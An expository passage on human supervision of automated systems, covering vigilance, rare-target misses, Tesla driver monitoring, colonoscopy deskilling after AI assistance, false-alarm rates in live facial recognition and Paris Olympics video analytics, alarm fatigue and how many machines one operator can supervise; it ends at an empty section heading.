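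The decrement is much less consistent when the person controls the pace. In the 42 studies, no signal lasted longer than 1.5 seconds, so a brief lapse meant a miss. An airport screener can stop the belt and look again. Speed and colleagues found that performance in such inspection tasks sometimes falls as quickly as in Mackworth's test, sometimes later and sometimes not at all. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024) found that specialists reading mammograms mostly improved as a session went on. They could look at each picture as long as they needed, and they may have cared more about finding a tumour than Mackworth's volunteers cared about watching a pointer. Someone supervising a car or a live camera is more like those volunteers, since the scene moves on whether or not they have understood it.

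### Rare targets and planted ones

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they haven't been watching for long. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which volunteers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

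Most of this comes from a change in the criterion. According to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets decide more quickly that nothing is there and raise fewer false alarms. Eye tracking shows that they look at fewer of the objects in each picture. The formula for β* given earlier justifies some of this reluctance to report a target, but searchers do not seem to give enough weight to the harm a miss can do.

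Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that some of these misses were mistakes in pressing keys. Their volunteers had got used to pressing the key for "nothing there", and the effect largely disappeared once they could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group then repeated the test with harder pictures resembling X-rayed luggage and found that many misses remained even when people could correct themselves.

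For a supervisor, the rare target is the machine's error, so a more accurate machine makes each remaining error harder to catch. The improvement can still reduce the number of errors that get through. Suppose supervisors miss errors at the rates in Wolfe's experiment, and an improved machine makes errors in 1% of cases instead of 10%. In 10,000 cases, the old machine makes 1,000 errors and its supervisor misses 160 (16%), while the new one makes 100 errors and its supervisor misses 30 (30%).

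Airports compensate for the rarity of real threats by showing screeners artificial ones. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* describes X-ray machines that insert realistic pictures of threats into the images of passengers' bags. A message confirms a correct detection or, if the screener does not respond in time, reveals the miss. If one bag in 1,000 contains a real threat, adding artificial threats to the images of 20 other bags raises the number of images with a threat from 1 to 21 in 1,000.

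The feedback seems to matter as much as the number of targets. In a 2007 series of experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of getting people to adopt a better criterion. Most failed, but a short burst of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked. Afterwards people kept a good criterion for a while, even though targets were rare again and they received no feedback. Planted targets suit jobs in which a mistaken response wastes only a few moments. They don't suit driving, because showing drivers a false hazard to test whether they are watching would be unsafe.

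### How many screens

In a 1998 control-room guide for the British Home Office, Emma Wallace and Charlie Diffley report that people detected 85% of target events when watching one monitor, 74% with four, 58% with six and 53% with nine.

Later guidance sets limits without much more evidence. *Human Factors of CCTV* (Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar, 2012) surveyed the research and found that most sources set a maximum of 16 pictures per operator. One set of field experiments led to a limit of nine pictures when there was a lot of movement and 16 when there was little. In another trial, ten traffic operators looked for objects on a motorway's hard shoulder, and they were more reliable but somewhat slower when they saw one picture at a time instead of four.

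Actual control rooms far exceed these figures. In *See no evil*, Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues cite one study in which one operator could be responsible for up to 175 cameras. Operators cope by choosing where to look, and habit and prejudice can influence that choice. They may follow a young man in a hooded top while something more serious happens on another screen.

It may be better to limit how much visual information an operator has to watch than how many screens. Hodgetts and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Matthew Stainer and colleagues in which detection worsened as the amount of visual information increased, whether it was in one scene or spread over several. One crowded station entrance could therefore be harder to monitor than several empty corridors.

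### The claim about 20 minutes

The security trade often claims that camera operators miss almost everything after about 20 minutes. Security Buyer's *Editor’s view* says they miss more than 90% of information and cites unnamed research that is "quoted extensively on the web". Another version of the claim is that operators miss 45% of activity after 12 minutes and 95% after 22. People who repeat it usually cite a 2002 article in the trade magazine *Security Oz*. The news item *surveillance is fun* (2005) calls it a rule of thumb that one person can watch six to eight screens for about 20 minutes "before everything goes blurry".

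Mary Green's 1999 guide to school security, an earlier source hosted by the US Office of Justice Programs, refers to experiments at Sandia National Laboratories some 20 years before, in which people watched monitors for several hours a day. It reports that after 20 minutes most people's attention had fallen "well below acceptable levels". It does not name the experiments, give their detection rates or define an acceptable level. *The Human Ceiling*, published by a company that sells software for watching security video, still cites the guide and Mackworth's test as evidence for the 20-minute limit, although Mackworth's participants were detecting more than 70% of the signals after two hours.

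Evidence from camera operators is mixed on whether detection collapses after 20 minutes. Donald (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, tested 42 working operators and 31 novices. Novices got worse over time, as did operators who usually did general surveillance. Specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved. Overall, participants detected only half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. Low detection throughout is a bigger problem than a sudden collapse at 20 minutes, and replacing the operator would not solve it.

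CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, quotes a European Union rule that airport screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time and then stop for at least 10. The limit in the United States was 30 minutes, but Speed and colleagues could not establish where it came from.

Buser and colleagues tested the European 20-minute limit on continuous screening in *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020). Professional screeners examined simulated X-ray images for an hour, some with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and others without breaks. Performance did not decline in either group. The breaks made the work less distressing but no more accurate. In a later trial, security officers screened real cabin baggage from a remote room for up to an hour. CASRA's *News & Newsletter* (2023) concludes that 30 to 40 minutes of continuous screening seems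 feasible if officers can stop early when their concentration fades.

The benefit of rotating staff depends on the job. Breaks restored detection in Mackworth's test, where each signal vanished immediately, but not in baggage screening, where the image stays on the screen. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* finds contradictory evidence on how long people should work without a break, and suggests that differences between jobs explain it. People watching live video need shorter spells than people checking still images, and a right to stop early also allows for differences between individuals.

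### Losing track of what the machine is doing

An alert operator can still be unprepared to take over. Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control rooms and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator therefore has to monitor a machine installed because it does the work better than the operator, and has to take over in unusual conditions, when the work demands the most skill. An operator who has only been watching also lacks the knowledge of the process's current state that comes from controlling it by hand.

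In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. After the failure, those who had worked with full automation were slower to make decisions by themselves. They had noticed as much of the information as the others but understood less of what it meant. These effects were smaller with partial automation, in which people still took part in the decision.

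Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments on automation in a meta-analysis. As machines took over more of the task, people's routine performance improved and their workload fell. But people coped worse when the automation failed, and their situation awareness was lower. These harms were most likely to appear when a machine went from supplying information to choosing the action.

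Whether more automation is worth the loss of operator skill depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose it fails in one of every 1,000 hazardous situations. With modest automation, the operator prevents an accident in 90% of those failures, and with more automation, in only 60%. The extra automation then adds 0.3 accidents per 1,000 hazardous situations. If it prevents more than 0.3 accidents in the other 999, it reduces accidents overall, even though the operator has become worse at handling emergencies.

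Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020), however, found no such trade-off among licensed nuclear plant operators in realistic simulators. Those operators had long training and worked in crews, whereas many of the earlier experiments used students doing simplified tasks. Drivers have far less training than a nuclear crew.

### Supervised driving

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Alberto Morando and colleagues (2021) recorded Tesla owners on ordinary journeys and found that they looked down or at the centre screen for longer when Autopilot was on than when they drove manually.

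The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It identified 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. For 109 crashes, it had enough data to estimate when the hazard came into view. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Most of the drivers braked or steered in the last second or not at all. These cases can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because NHTSA had no count of the times drivers stepped in successfully, but they show that lack of time was not the main explanation for many of the crashes.

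NHTSA concluded that Tesla's automation had a weak system for keeping drivers engaged and few limits on how drivers could use it. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more warnings. Crashes continued, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. In October 2025 it began another investigation, into reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights and driven into opposing lanes. Drivers have much less time to respond to errors of that kind than to a stationary lorry in plain view.

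A driver cannot hand over to a colleague every 20 minutes, so manufacturers rely on monitoring the driver's attention. Early versions of Tesla's Autopilot measured small forces on the steering wheel, which can show that a hand is there but not where the driver is looking. Tesla later added a cabin camera, which can follow the driver's eyes and head. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, rated the safeguards on 14 partly automated systems. It judged one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including both of Tesla's. IIHS also followed 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month and found that they soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated. It concluded that reminders change what drivers do but do not necessarily make them more attentive.

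A test-track experiment by Trent Victor, Emma Tivesten and colleagues (2018) shows that drivers can watch the road and still fail to prevent a crash. Seventy-six people supervised a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour, with reminders that kept them watching the road and holding the wheel. The car then failed to respond to an obstacle in its lane, either a stationary car or a large bag, and 21 of the drivers hit it. They were looking at the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. A camera monitoring these drivers would have recorded them as attentive. It would have detected that the operator in Tempe was watching a television show, but it cannot detect whether a driver who sees a hazard intends to act.

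### Colonoscopy after AI

Supervisors need to keep their skill at the task as well as the habit of watching. The most direct evidence of how AI assistance affects such skill comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. As they draw a camera back through the bowel to look for growths called polyps, AI software analyses the same live video and draws a box around anything that looks like one. Doctors' performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. A meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials, cited in the review *Colorectal Cancer*, found that AI raised this rate by a relative 20% while doctors were using it.

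Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied whether introducing the same software affected examinations done without it. They compared unaided colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 after it. The association remained after adjustment for other recorded differences. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found an adenoma in about one more patient in every 17.

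The study was observational, so it cannot establish that AI caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review that found no other direct evidence of lost skill, lists changes over time, differences between patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations. Workload is another possible explanation, because the centres' total rose from 795 examinations in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including 734 with AI, and busier doctors may search less carefully. Even with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the original 28.4%. Either the doctors' own detection had declined by more than the software improved it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

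A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI in colonoscopies (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues: *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that needs no laboratory confirmation.

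| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the increase among inexperienced doctors using AI was statistically significant. After the researchers removed the software, neither group differed significantly from its starting level.

The two studies addressed different questions. Doctors in Poland alternated between examinations with and without AI during the same months, while those in Norway had stopped using AI altogether by the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors return to working without AI. An earlier laboratory study found that people moved their eyes less when the software was on. This habit could carry over into the next unaided examination and fade over the following weeks.

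The Norwegian result may also be less reassuring than it looks. AI made no measurable difference to what the experienced doctors found, so they may never have relied on it, in which case they would have lost little skill by using it. The result for that group is also statistically compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the study, which took most of them around two years, and that learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

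A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found that unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Ordinary learning over time could have affected this result too. The Polish result is best treated as a warning about alternating between aided and unaided work, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

### Practice without the machine

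The obvious way to keep a skill is to work regularly without the machine. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that institutions should require this of people who supervise AI, much as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. The Norwegian trial offers some indirect support, since doctors who returned to unaided work performed about as well as before.

Aviation research suggests that practice should cover mental skills as well as manual ones, because the mental skills are more likely to fade. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, even though many seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed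 instrument. Those who reported letting their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse on these mental tasks. For a person supervising a camera system, the equivalent practice would be searching raw video and deciding what deserves attention, without any alerts.

Employers would also need a way to notice when a skill is slipping, because ordinary results are too noisy to show it. A doctor who finds adenomas in 28% of patients could easily find them in 22% of the next 100 by chance, a drop as large as the whole Polish decline. Pooling results across many doctors would reduce the noise but hide any individual who had got worse. Clinics could instead have each doctor search the same recorded videos, which contain known polyps, without AI once or twice a year.

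## False alarms and the volume of alerts

Even an attentive, well-practised supervisor has to decide which alerts to believe. When the software is meant to detect something rare, the share of its alerts that are correct, known as the positive predictive value, can be low even if the software is very accurate. This is because a small error rate applied to a huge number of harmless cases produces many false alarms.

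### How rarity affects the share of correct alerts

Suppose that N faces pass a camera and that a proportion p of them, the base rate, belong to people on the watchlist. With H as the hit rate and F as the false alarm rate, the software raises N × p × H correct alerts and N × (1 − p) × F false ones. Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts removes N and gives the positive predictive value (PPV):

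PPV = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

If software with a 90% hit rate scans 100,000 faces during a five-hour deployment, and 20 of them belong to people on the watchlist, it finds 18 of the 20. The number of false alerts depends on how often it wrongly matches the other 99,980 faces to people on the watchlist.

| False alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV | Average time between alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
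| 1 in 1,000 | 18 | 100 | 15% | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18 | 10 | 64% | 11 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18 | 1 | 95% | 16 minutes |

At a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, nearly two alerts in three are right (18 of 28), and officers have several minutes to deal with each. At 1 in 1,000, the software still correctly ignores 99.9% of the people who are not on the list, but about five alerts in six are wrong (100 of 118). Officers who stopped everyone it flagged would wrongly stop 100 people. At five minutes per conversation, those stops would take more than eight hours of police time, compared with 50 minutes for the 10 false alerts at the lower rate. Officers could reject more alerts at the screen instead, but they would also reject some of the 18 correct ones, since people often misjudge whether two pictures show the same stranger.

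The base rate matters as much as the software. If the police moved the camera to a street where only two of the 100,000 passers-by were on the watchlist, the same software, with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, would produce about two correct alerts and 10 false ones. The PPV would drop from 64% to 15%.

### The published record of live facial recognition

Police forces usually publicise the error rate per face, which is the chance that a passer-by who is not on a watchlist is wrongly flagged. The passer-by may want to know that rate, but an officer looking at an alert needs the error rate per alert, which is the chance that the alert is wrong. The rate per face is far smaller because nearly all faces raise no alert.

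The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 10 false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. Jacques's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025) gives the total number of alerts as 2,077. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports nine incorrect alerts out of 292 in a five-month trial in 2026. British Transport Police tested live facial recognition at London railway stations and by June 2026 had received one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology.

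| Police force | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | Over 3,000,000 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The rail trial had the same error rate per face as the Metropolitan Police, but its only alert was wrong. Few people on its watchlist may have passed the cameras, or the software may have missed those who did. The published counts are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The journalist Lu-Hai Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by September the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces and had cost £320,000, with one false match and no arrests resulting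 directly from the technology.

The Western Australian force gives a total of 292 alerts, then prints "0.00065%" beside the nine that were incorrect. A reader could easily take this to mean that 0.00065% of the alerts were wrong, but the percentage is calculated per face, and about 3% of the alerts were wrong. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of individual deployments, also calculates its "false alert rate" per face. In Harlesden on 26 June, one of the six alerts was false, but the log gives the rate as 0.018% because the cameras scanned about 5,400 faces.

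Such deployments are unusual. From January to August 2026, the log lists about 2,370 alerts, of which the force confirmed 13 (0.5%) as false. It lists roughly 37 more as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of those were false, about 98% of the alerts would have been correct. In 2020, 87.5% of the force's alerts were false, according to the local news site SE Londoner.

Because these error rates are low, officers have few false alerts to deal with but also get little practice at recognising them. The Metropolitan Police made 203 deployments in the year to September 2025 and had 10 false alerts, or about one for every 20 deployments. Officers spoke to six of the 10 people wrongly flagged, each for less than five minutes, and did not stop the other four. They arrested none of them. Ten cases are too few to show how reliably officers catch the software's mistakes.

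Eight of the 10 false alerts involved Black people, the BBC reports. The force says that the sample is very small and the imbalance is not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the share of Black people among those at risk of a false alert, which depends on who walked past and who on the watchlist they could be mistaken for. If half of those at risk were Black, eight or more of the 10 would be Black by chance about 5% of the time; if a quarter were, about once in 2,400 times.

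A correct alert does not always need a response. At Tooting Broadway on 26 March 2026, all 15 alerts were recorded as correct, but two led to an arrest and 12 to no action. The published totals also leave out misses, because nobody knows how many people on a watchlist walked past unrecognised. A force could therefore report a low false alert rate even if its software missed most of the people on its watchlist who walked past.

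### Video surveillance at the 2024 Paris Games

Other systems look for events instead of particular people. France tested such software around the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games, under a 2023 law that allowed it to analyse live video for events such as a person entering a forbidden area or leaving a bag behind. The state railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen video operators, so automatic alerts would be useful to it. But if each camera raised one false alarm a week, the operators would receive one about every nine seconds.

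The Comité d'évaluation, an official committee, published its findings in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The table shows results from SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the Paris police.

| Event | Where and when | Alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 79% |
| Person in a forbidden area | SNCF, six events | 893 | 74% |
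| Dense crowd | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 88% |
| Dense crowd | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 90% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 22% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 629 | 33% |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 100% |
| Start of a fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 57% |
| Sudden crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 100% |

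The last three rows are based on too few alerts to support firm conclusions. The large differences between the other rows make sense. A person on a railway track is fairly easy to define and see, although the software sometimes reported people near the platform edge as being on the track because their heads and shoulders overlapped it in the flat image. An abandoned bag is harder to identify, since its owner may be sitting nearby or standing just outside the picture. The software also mistook benches, puddles and people sitting still for abandoned objects, and car headlights and illuminated signs for flames.

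The evaluators distinguished technical false alarms, in which the software misread the scene, from operational ones, in which it correctly reported something nobody needed to know about, such as a maintenance worker on the track. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects. Of these, 168 were technically wrong, 81 correctly identified cleaning equipment, and only 21 were worth an operator's attention. The share of correct alerts was therefore 38% by the technical definition and 8% by the operational one. The second figure is a better guide to the operator's workload, although a supplier would naturally quote the first.

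RATP's operators received 2,085 alerts during the Olympics and judged 14 of them relevant to their work. The number was low partly because exceptionally many police and security staff were already present and could deal with problems before anyone at a screen called for help. The software might be more useful on an ordinary night, when fewer people are on patrol. The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, considered the results too limited to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it.

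The trial provided little evidence about misses. To count them, people would have had to watch the same video without the software's help, which the organisations rarely arranged. At one site outside Paris, the software detected two police patrols entering a closed area. The police checked whether there had been any others only after the committee asked. They found none, but two patrols on a single day are too few to establish a hit rate.

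The Cannes film festival, part of the same national trial, had the largest volume of alerts. The city assigned one municipal police officer per shift to monitor software from another supplier, which raised 37,194 alarms. Spread evenly over the festival's 12 days, that is about one every 28 seconds, day and night, too many for even a diligent officer to keep up with. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, found none that required sending anyone, and left the other 11,555 unprocessed.

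### How people respond to frequent false alarms

People may stop responding to alarms even when they have time to respond, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites research in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid, and in which intensive care nurses faced up to 350 alarms per bed each day, or about one every four minutes.

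Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded alarms from the monitors of 461 patients in five American intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but about 187 per bed each day made a sound. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that indicated abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Some came from poor electrical contact with the patient's skin, and others from software that misread an unusual but harmless heartbeat.

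Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at work in a children's hospital and timed their responses to alarms. On the ordinary ward, 99% of the alarms required no action. Nurses took longer to respond when they had received more of these alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so false alarms may not explain all of the delay. Nurses whose patients set off many alarms are probably also busier, which alone would slow their responses.

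Laboratory experiments can control for workload. James Bliss and colleagues (1995) gave students a demanding main task and interrupted it with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, so those whose alarms were genuine 25% of the time responded to about 25% of them. Most of the other students responded to all of the alarms or almost none.

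Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell which alarms are genuine, because frequent false alarms can then lead them to miss genuine ones. In the facial recognition example with 100 false alerts, the PPV is 15%. Officers who responded to a random 15% of the alerts would act on about three of the 18 correct ones. The software's hit rate would still be 90%, but the software and officers together would find only 14% of the people on the list.

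Operators usually have some way to tell genuine alarms from false ones. In four experiments with 256 participants, Dietrich Manzey and colleagues (2014) found that people ignored many alarms when no more than half were genuine and they could not check them. When participants could look at the underlying data, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took some effort. The benefit shrank when they had to do other work at the same time. Police officers can compare two photographs, so they should be less prone to ignoring alerts than Bliss's students were. The officer at Cannes could look at the video but had little time to do it.

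Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts issued to American air traffic controllers at work, each warning that two aircraft might come too close. Although 45% were false, the researchers found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored genuine ones or responded more slowly. Controllers were already following the aircraft on radar and had often dealt with the conflict before the alert appeared. An operator who looks at a camera only when software raises an alert has no such prior knowledge of the scene.

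Experiments also suggest that false alarms damage an operator's use of a machine more than misses do. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley (2007) asked 32 students to steer a cursor while watching a set of gauges, with automated help in detecting faults. One version of the help gave mostly false alarms, and another, equally unreliable, mostly missed faults. Students did worse overall with the version prone to false alarms. They became less willing to act on an alarm, as expected, but also relied less on the system when it was silent. With the version prone to misses, they mainly stopped trusting the silence and checked the gauges more often.

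This does not mean that designers should always prefer misses, because the experiment measured how well people used the automation, and its errors had no serious consequences. A missed cardiac arrest can kill a patient, while a false alarm sends a nurse on a short walk. False alarms can also be dangerous in themselves, as when a gun-detection alert brought armed police to a pupil at a Baltimore County school in 2025. The experiments suggest that each false alarm also makes the operator less likely to respond to the next genuine one, a harm that is easy to overlook in the earlier formula for β*.

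Conklin and colleagues argue that ignoring such alarms is a rational response to experience. Someone who has seen the same warning prove harmless hundreds of times has good reason to expect it to be harmless again. If they are right, telling operators to take every alert seriously will achieve little unless the alerts improve.

### Ways to reduce the number of alerts

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the alert threshold. Cannes did this for events after its film festival, and both officers and managers called the change decisive. At the Christmas market, the software led police to check one suspected weapon, a blunt replica sword won at a funfair stall.

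A higher threshold can make the software miss real events, and these misses are hard to notice because nothing appears on the screen. RATP set the speed for detecting sudden crowd movements so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. Its operators could not tell whether the crowds had stayed calm or the software had missed something. The evaluation committee wanted staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag or entering a forbidden area, to see whether the software reported them. Repeating these tests at several thresholds would show how many more real events the software misses with each reduction in false alarms.

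**Limits on time.** An organisation can also switch off detection during certain hours. The French evaluators suggest doing this when no patrol is available to respond, such as at night. However, the transport operators found that most intrusions onto the tracks happened at night, so switching off detection then would remove many genuine alerts along with the false ones. It would also hide the evidence that a night patrol was needed.

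Software can group repeated alerts about the same thing. Without this, a maintenance crew working on a track for an hour can set off dozens of alerts. RATP's supplier set a minimum interval between alerts of the same type from the same part of a camera's view. Because the network was busy, RATP reduced the interval to 30 seconds to avoid missing something important. If a second person steps onto the track 10 seconds after the first, the operator gets no new alert and may not look back at the picture. Grouping is safer if the software keeps a visible count and raises a new alert when the number of people changes.

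A system can grade its alerts by the strength of the evidence instead of treating them all alike. Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey (2014) compared ordinary alarms with alarms graded by likelihood, while participants also worked on another task. Those with graded alarms trusted the system more and did better at both tasks, because they could focus on the alarms most likely to be genuine. They did best when they could also check the underlying data.

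Grading leaves the weak alerts on the screen, but a busy operator may never open them. Suppose that 24 of the 118 alerts in the earlier example are strong, and 14 of those are correct. Of the 94 weak alerts, only four are correct. An operator who ignores the weak alerts has 80% fewer to check but misses four of the 18 people. This has the same effect as raising the threshold, but without anyone deciding that it was acceptable.

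Officers in Western Australia consider the similarity score when they assess an alert, but a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the match is right. That chance also depends on the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, so the same score deserves less confidence where that share is likely to be low.

A second automated filter can check the first program's alerts before a person sees them. Suppose it keeps 95% of the correct alerts and 10% of the false ones. The 118 alerts become about 27, and the PPV rises from 15% to 63%, but one more person on the watchlist goes unnoticed. This assumes that the two programs tend to make different mistakes. If glare or close lookalikes cause errors in both, the second might let through half of the false alerts, and the PPV would be only about 25%. Two products trained on similar pictures could well share weaknesses.

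Conklin and colleagues propose a filter that also takes account of how busy the operator is. They designed it for a sailor who monitors a submarine's computer network for attacks while helping to run its combat system. The filter estimates workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, recent manoeuvres and the number of other vessels nearby. It holds back low-value alerts when the sailor is busy, but interrupts more readily when the submarine's communications are open to attack, because the busiest moments can also be the most dangerous.

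Nobody has yet tested whether those measurements predict how well a sailor reviews alerts, and Conklin and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis. They also warn that operators may start approving whatever the filter lets through. Their design therefore stores every alert it handles automatically and has a person regularly review a sample of them. Without such a sample, an operator cannot tell that the filter is discarding genuine alerts.

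Better images can reduce false alarms without hiding real events. At Cannes, weapon detection improved between the festival and the Christmas market, partly because the city used lower-mounted cameras. The software detected soldiers' rifles that it had previously missed, but it still flagged pushchairs and bag straps as weapons. In the Paris trial, the software worked better in enclosed corridors than in open spaces, where lighting and weather varied more. Staff had set it up in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics forced them to switch some cameras off. Setting up each camera takes time, and staff may have to start again if a knock shifts its view.

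## One person supervising many machines

Filters like these free some of an operator's time, which an employer can use to assign that operator more machines. Driverless taxis depend on one person supervising several of them, because a taxi that needs a full-time supervisor saves nothing on a driver's wages. How many machines one person can manage depends mostly on how often the machines need help and whether several need it at once.

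### Neglect time and interaction time

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can supervise without loss of performance. In 2003, the robotics researchers Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed estimating it from neglect time (NT), which is how long a machine runs well unattended, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator then needs to get it running well again.

Suppose a drone flies well for 10 minutes and then needs one minute of attention. During those 10 minutes, the operator can spend a minute on each of 10 other drones before returning to the first. One person can therefore supervise 11 drones:

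fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1

This assumes that the drones take turns perfectly. In practice two may need help at once, or the operator may not notice that one has a problem. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) therefore added waiting time (WT):

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits a minute on average, the number one operator can supervise falls from 11 to 6. The formula accounts for waiting only roughly, because a drone waiting in a queue loses useful time but does not occupy the operator. Time the operator spends working out what a drone has been doing does leave less time for the other drones.

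In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of drone missions, accounting for the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted fan-out (the number of drones one person can supervise) by up to 67%. Most of this waiting occurred because operators had lost track of the situation and did not realise that a drone needed attention. Even when the drones acted automatically unless the operator objected, accounting for waiting cut the prediction by 36%. A display that makes a drone in trouble obvious might therefore raise fan-out more than training operators to work faster.

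### Experiments with several machines

Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly simulated missions with one drone and with two, while searching for targets and watching for faults. An autopilot and audible alerts each improved performance by reducing interference between these tasks.

People can supervise more machines if they don't have to steer them. Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect simulated missiles that otherwise flew themselves. The participants supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16. The researchers suggested that performance starts to suffer when operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. An employer can measure how busy operators are in a new job without knowing the fan-out in advance.

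Adding more machines can reduce what the whole team achieves. In a simulated search for disaster victims, Huadong Wang, Michael Lewis and colleagues (2009) had people steer 4, 8 or 12 robots while looking for victims in the camera images. Performance improved when the number of robots rose from 4 to 8 but declined when it rose from 8 to 12.

One person can supervise many more machines when each command moves a whole group. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2025), Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker studied a military field exercise in which one commander directed a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground robots. The commander chose a plan for a group, and the robots worked out their own movements. Body sensors were used to continuously estimate the commander's workload, which often passed the threshold for overload but stayed there for only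 a few minutes at a time. The commander still completed the missions.

Fan-out depends on treating each machine as a separate job, so it does not apply well to a swarm. A commander who takes a minute to give one instruction that moves 20 robots has spent only three seconds per robot, but cannot check what all 20 cameras show in that minute. The exercise is good evidence that a person can direct a large swarm, but much weaker evidence that they can catch one robot's mistake.

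### Why queues grow suddenly

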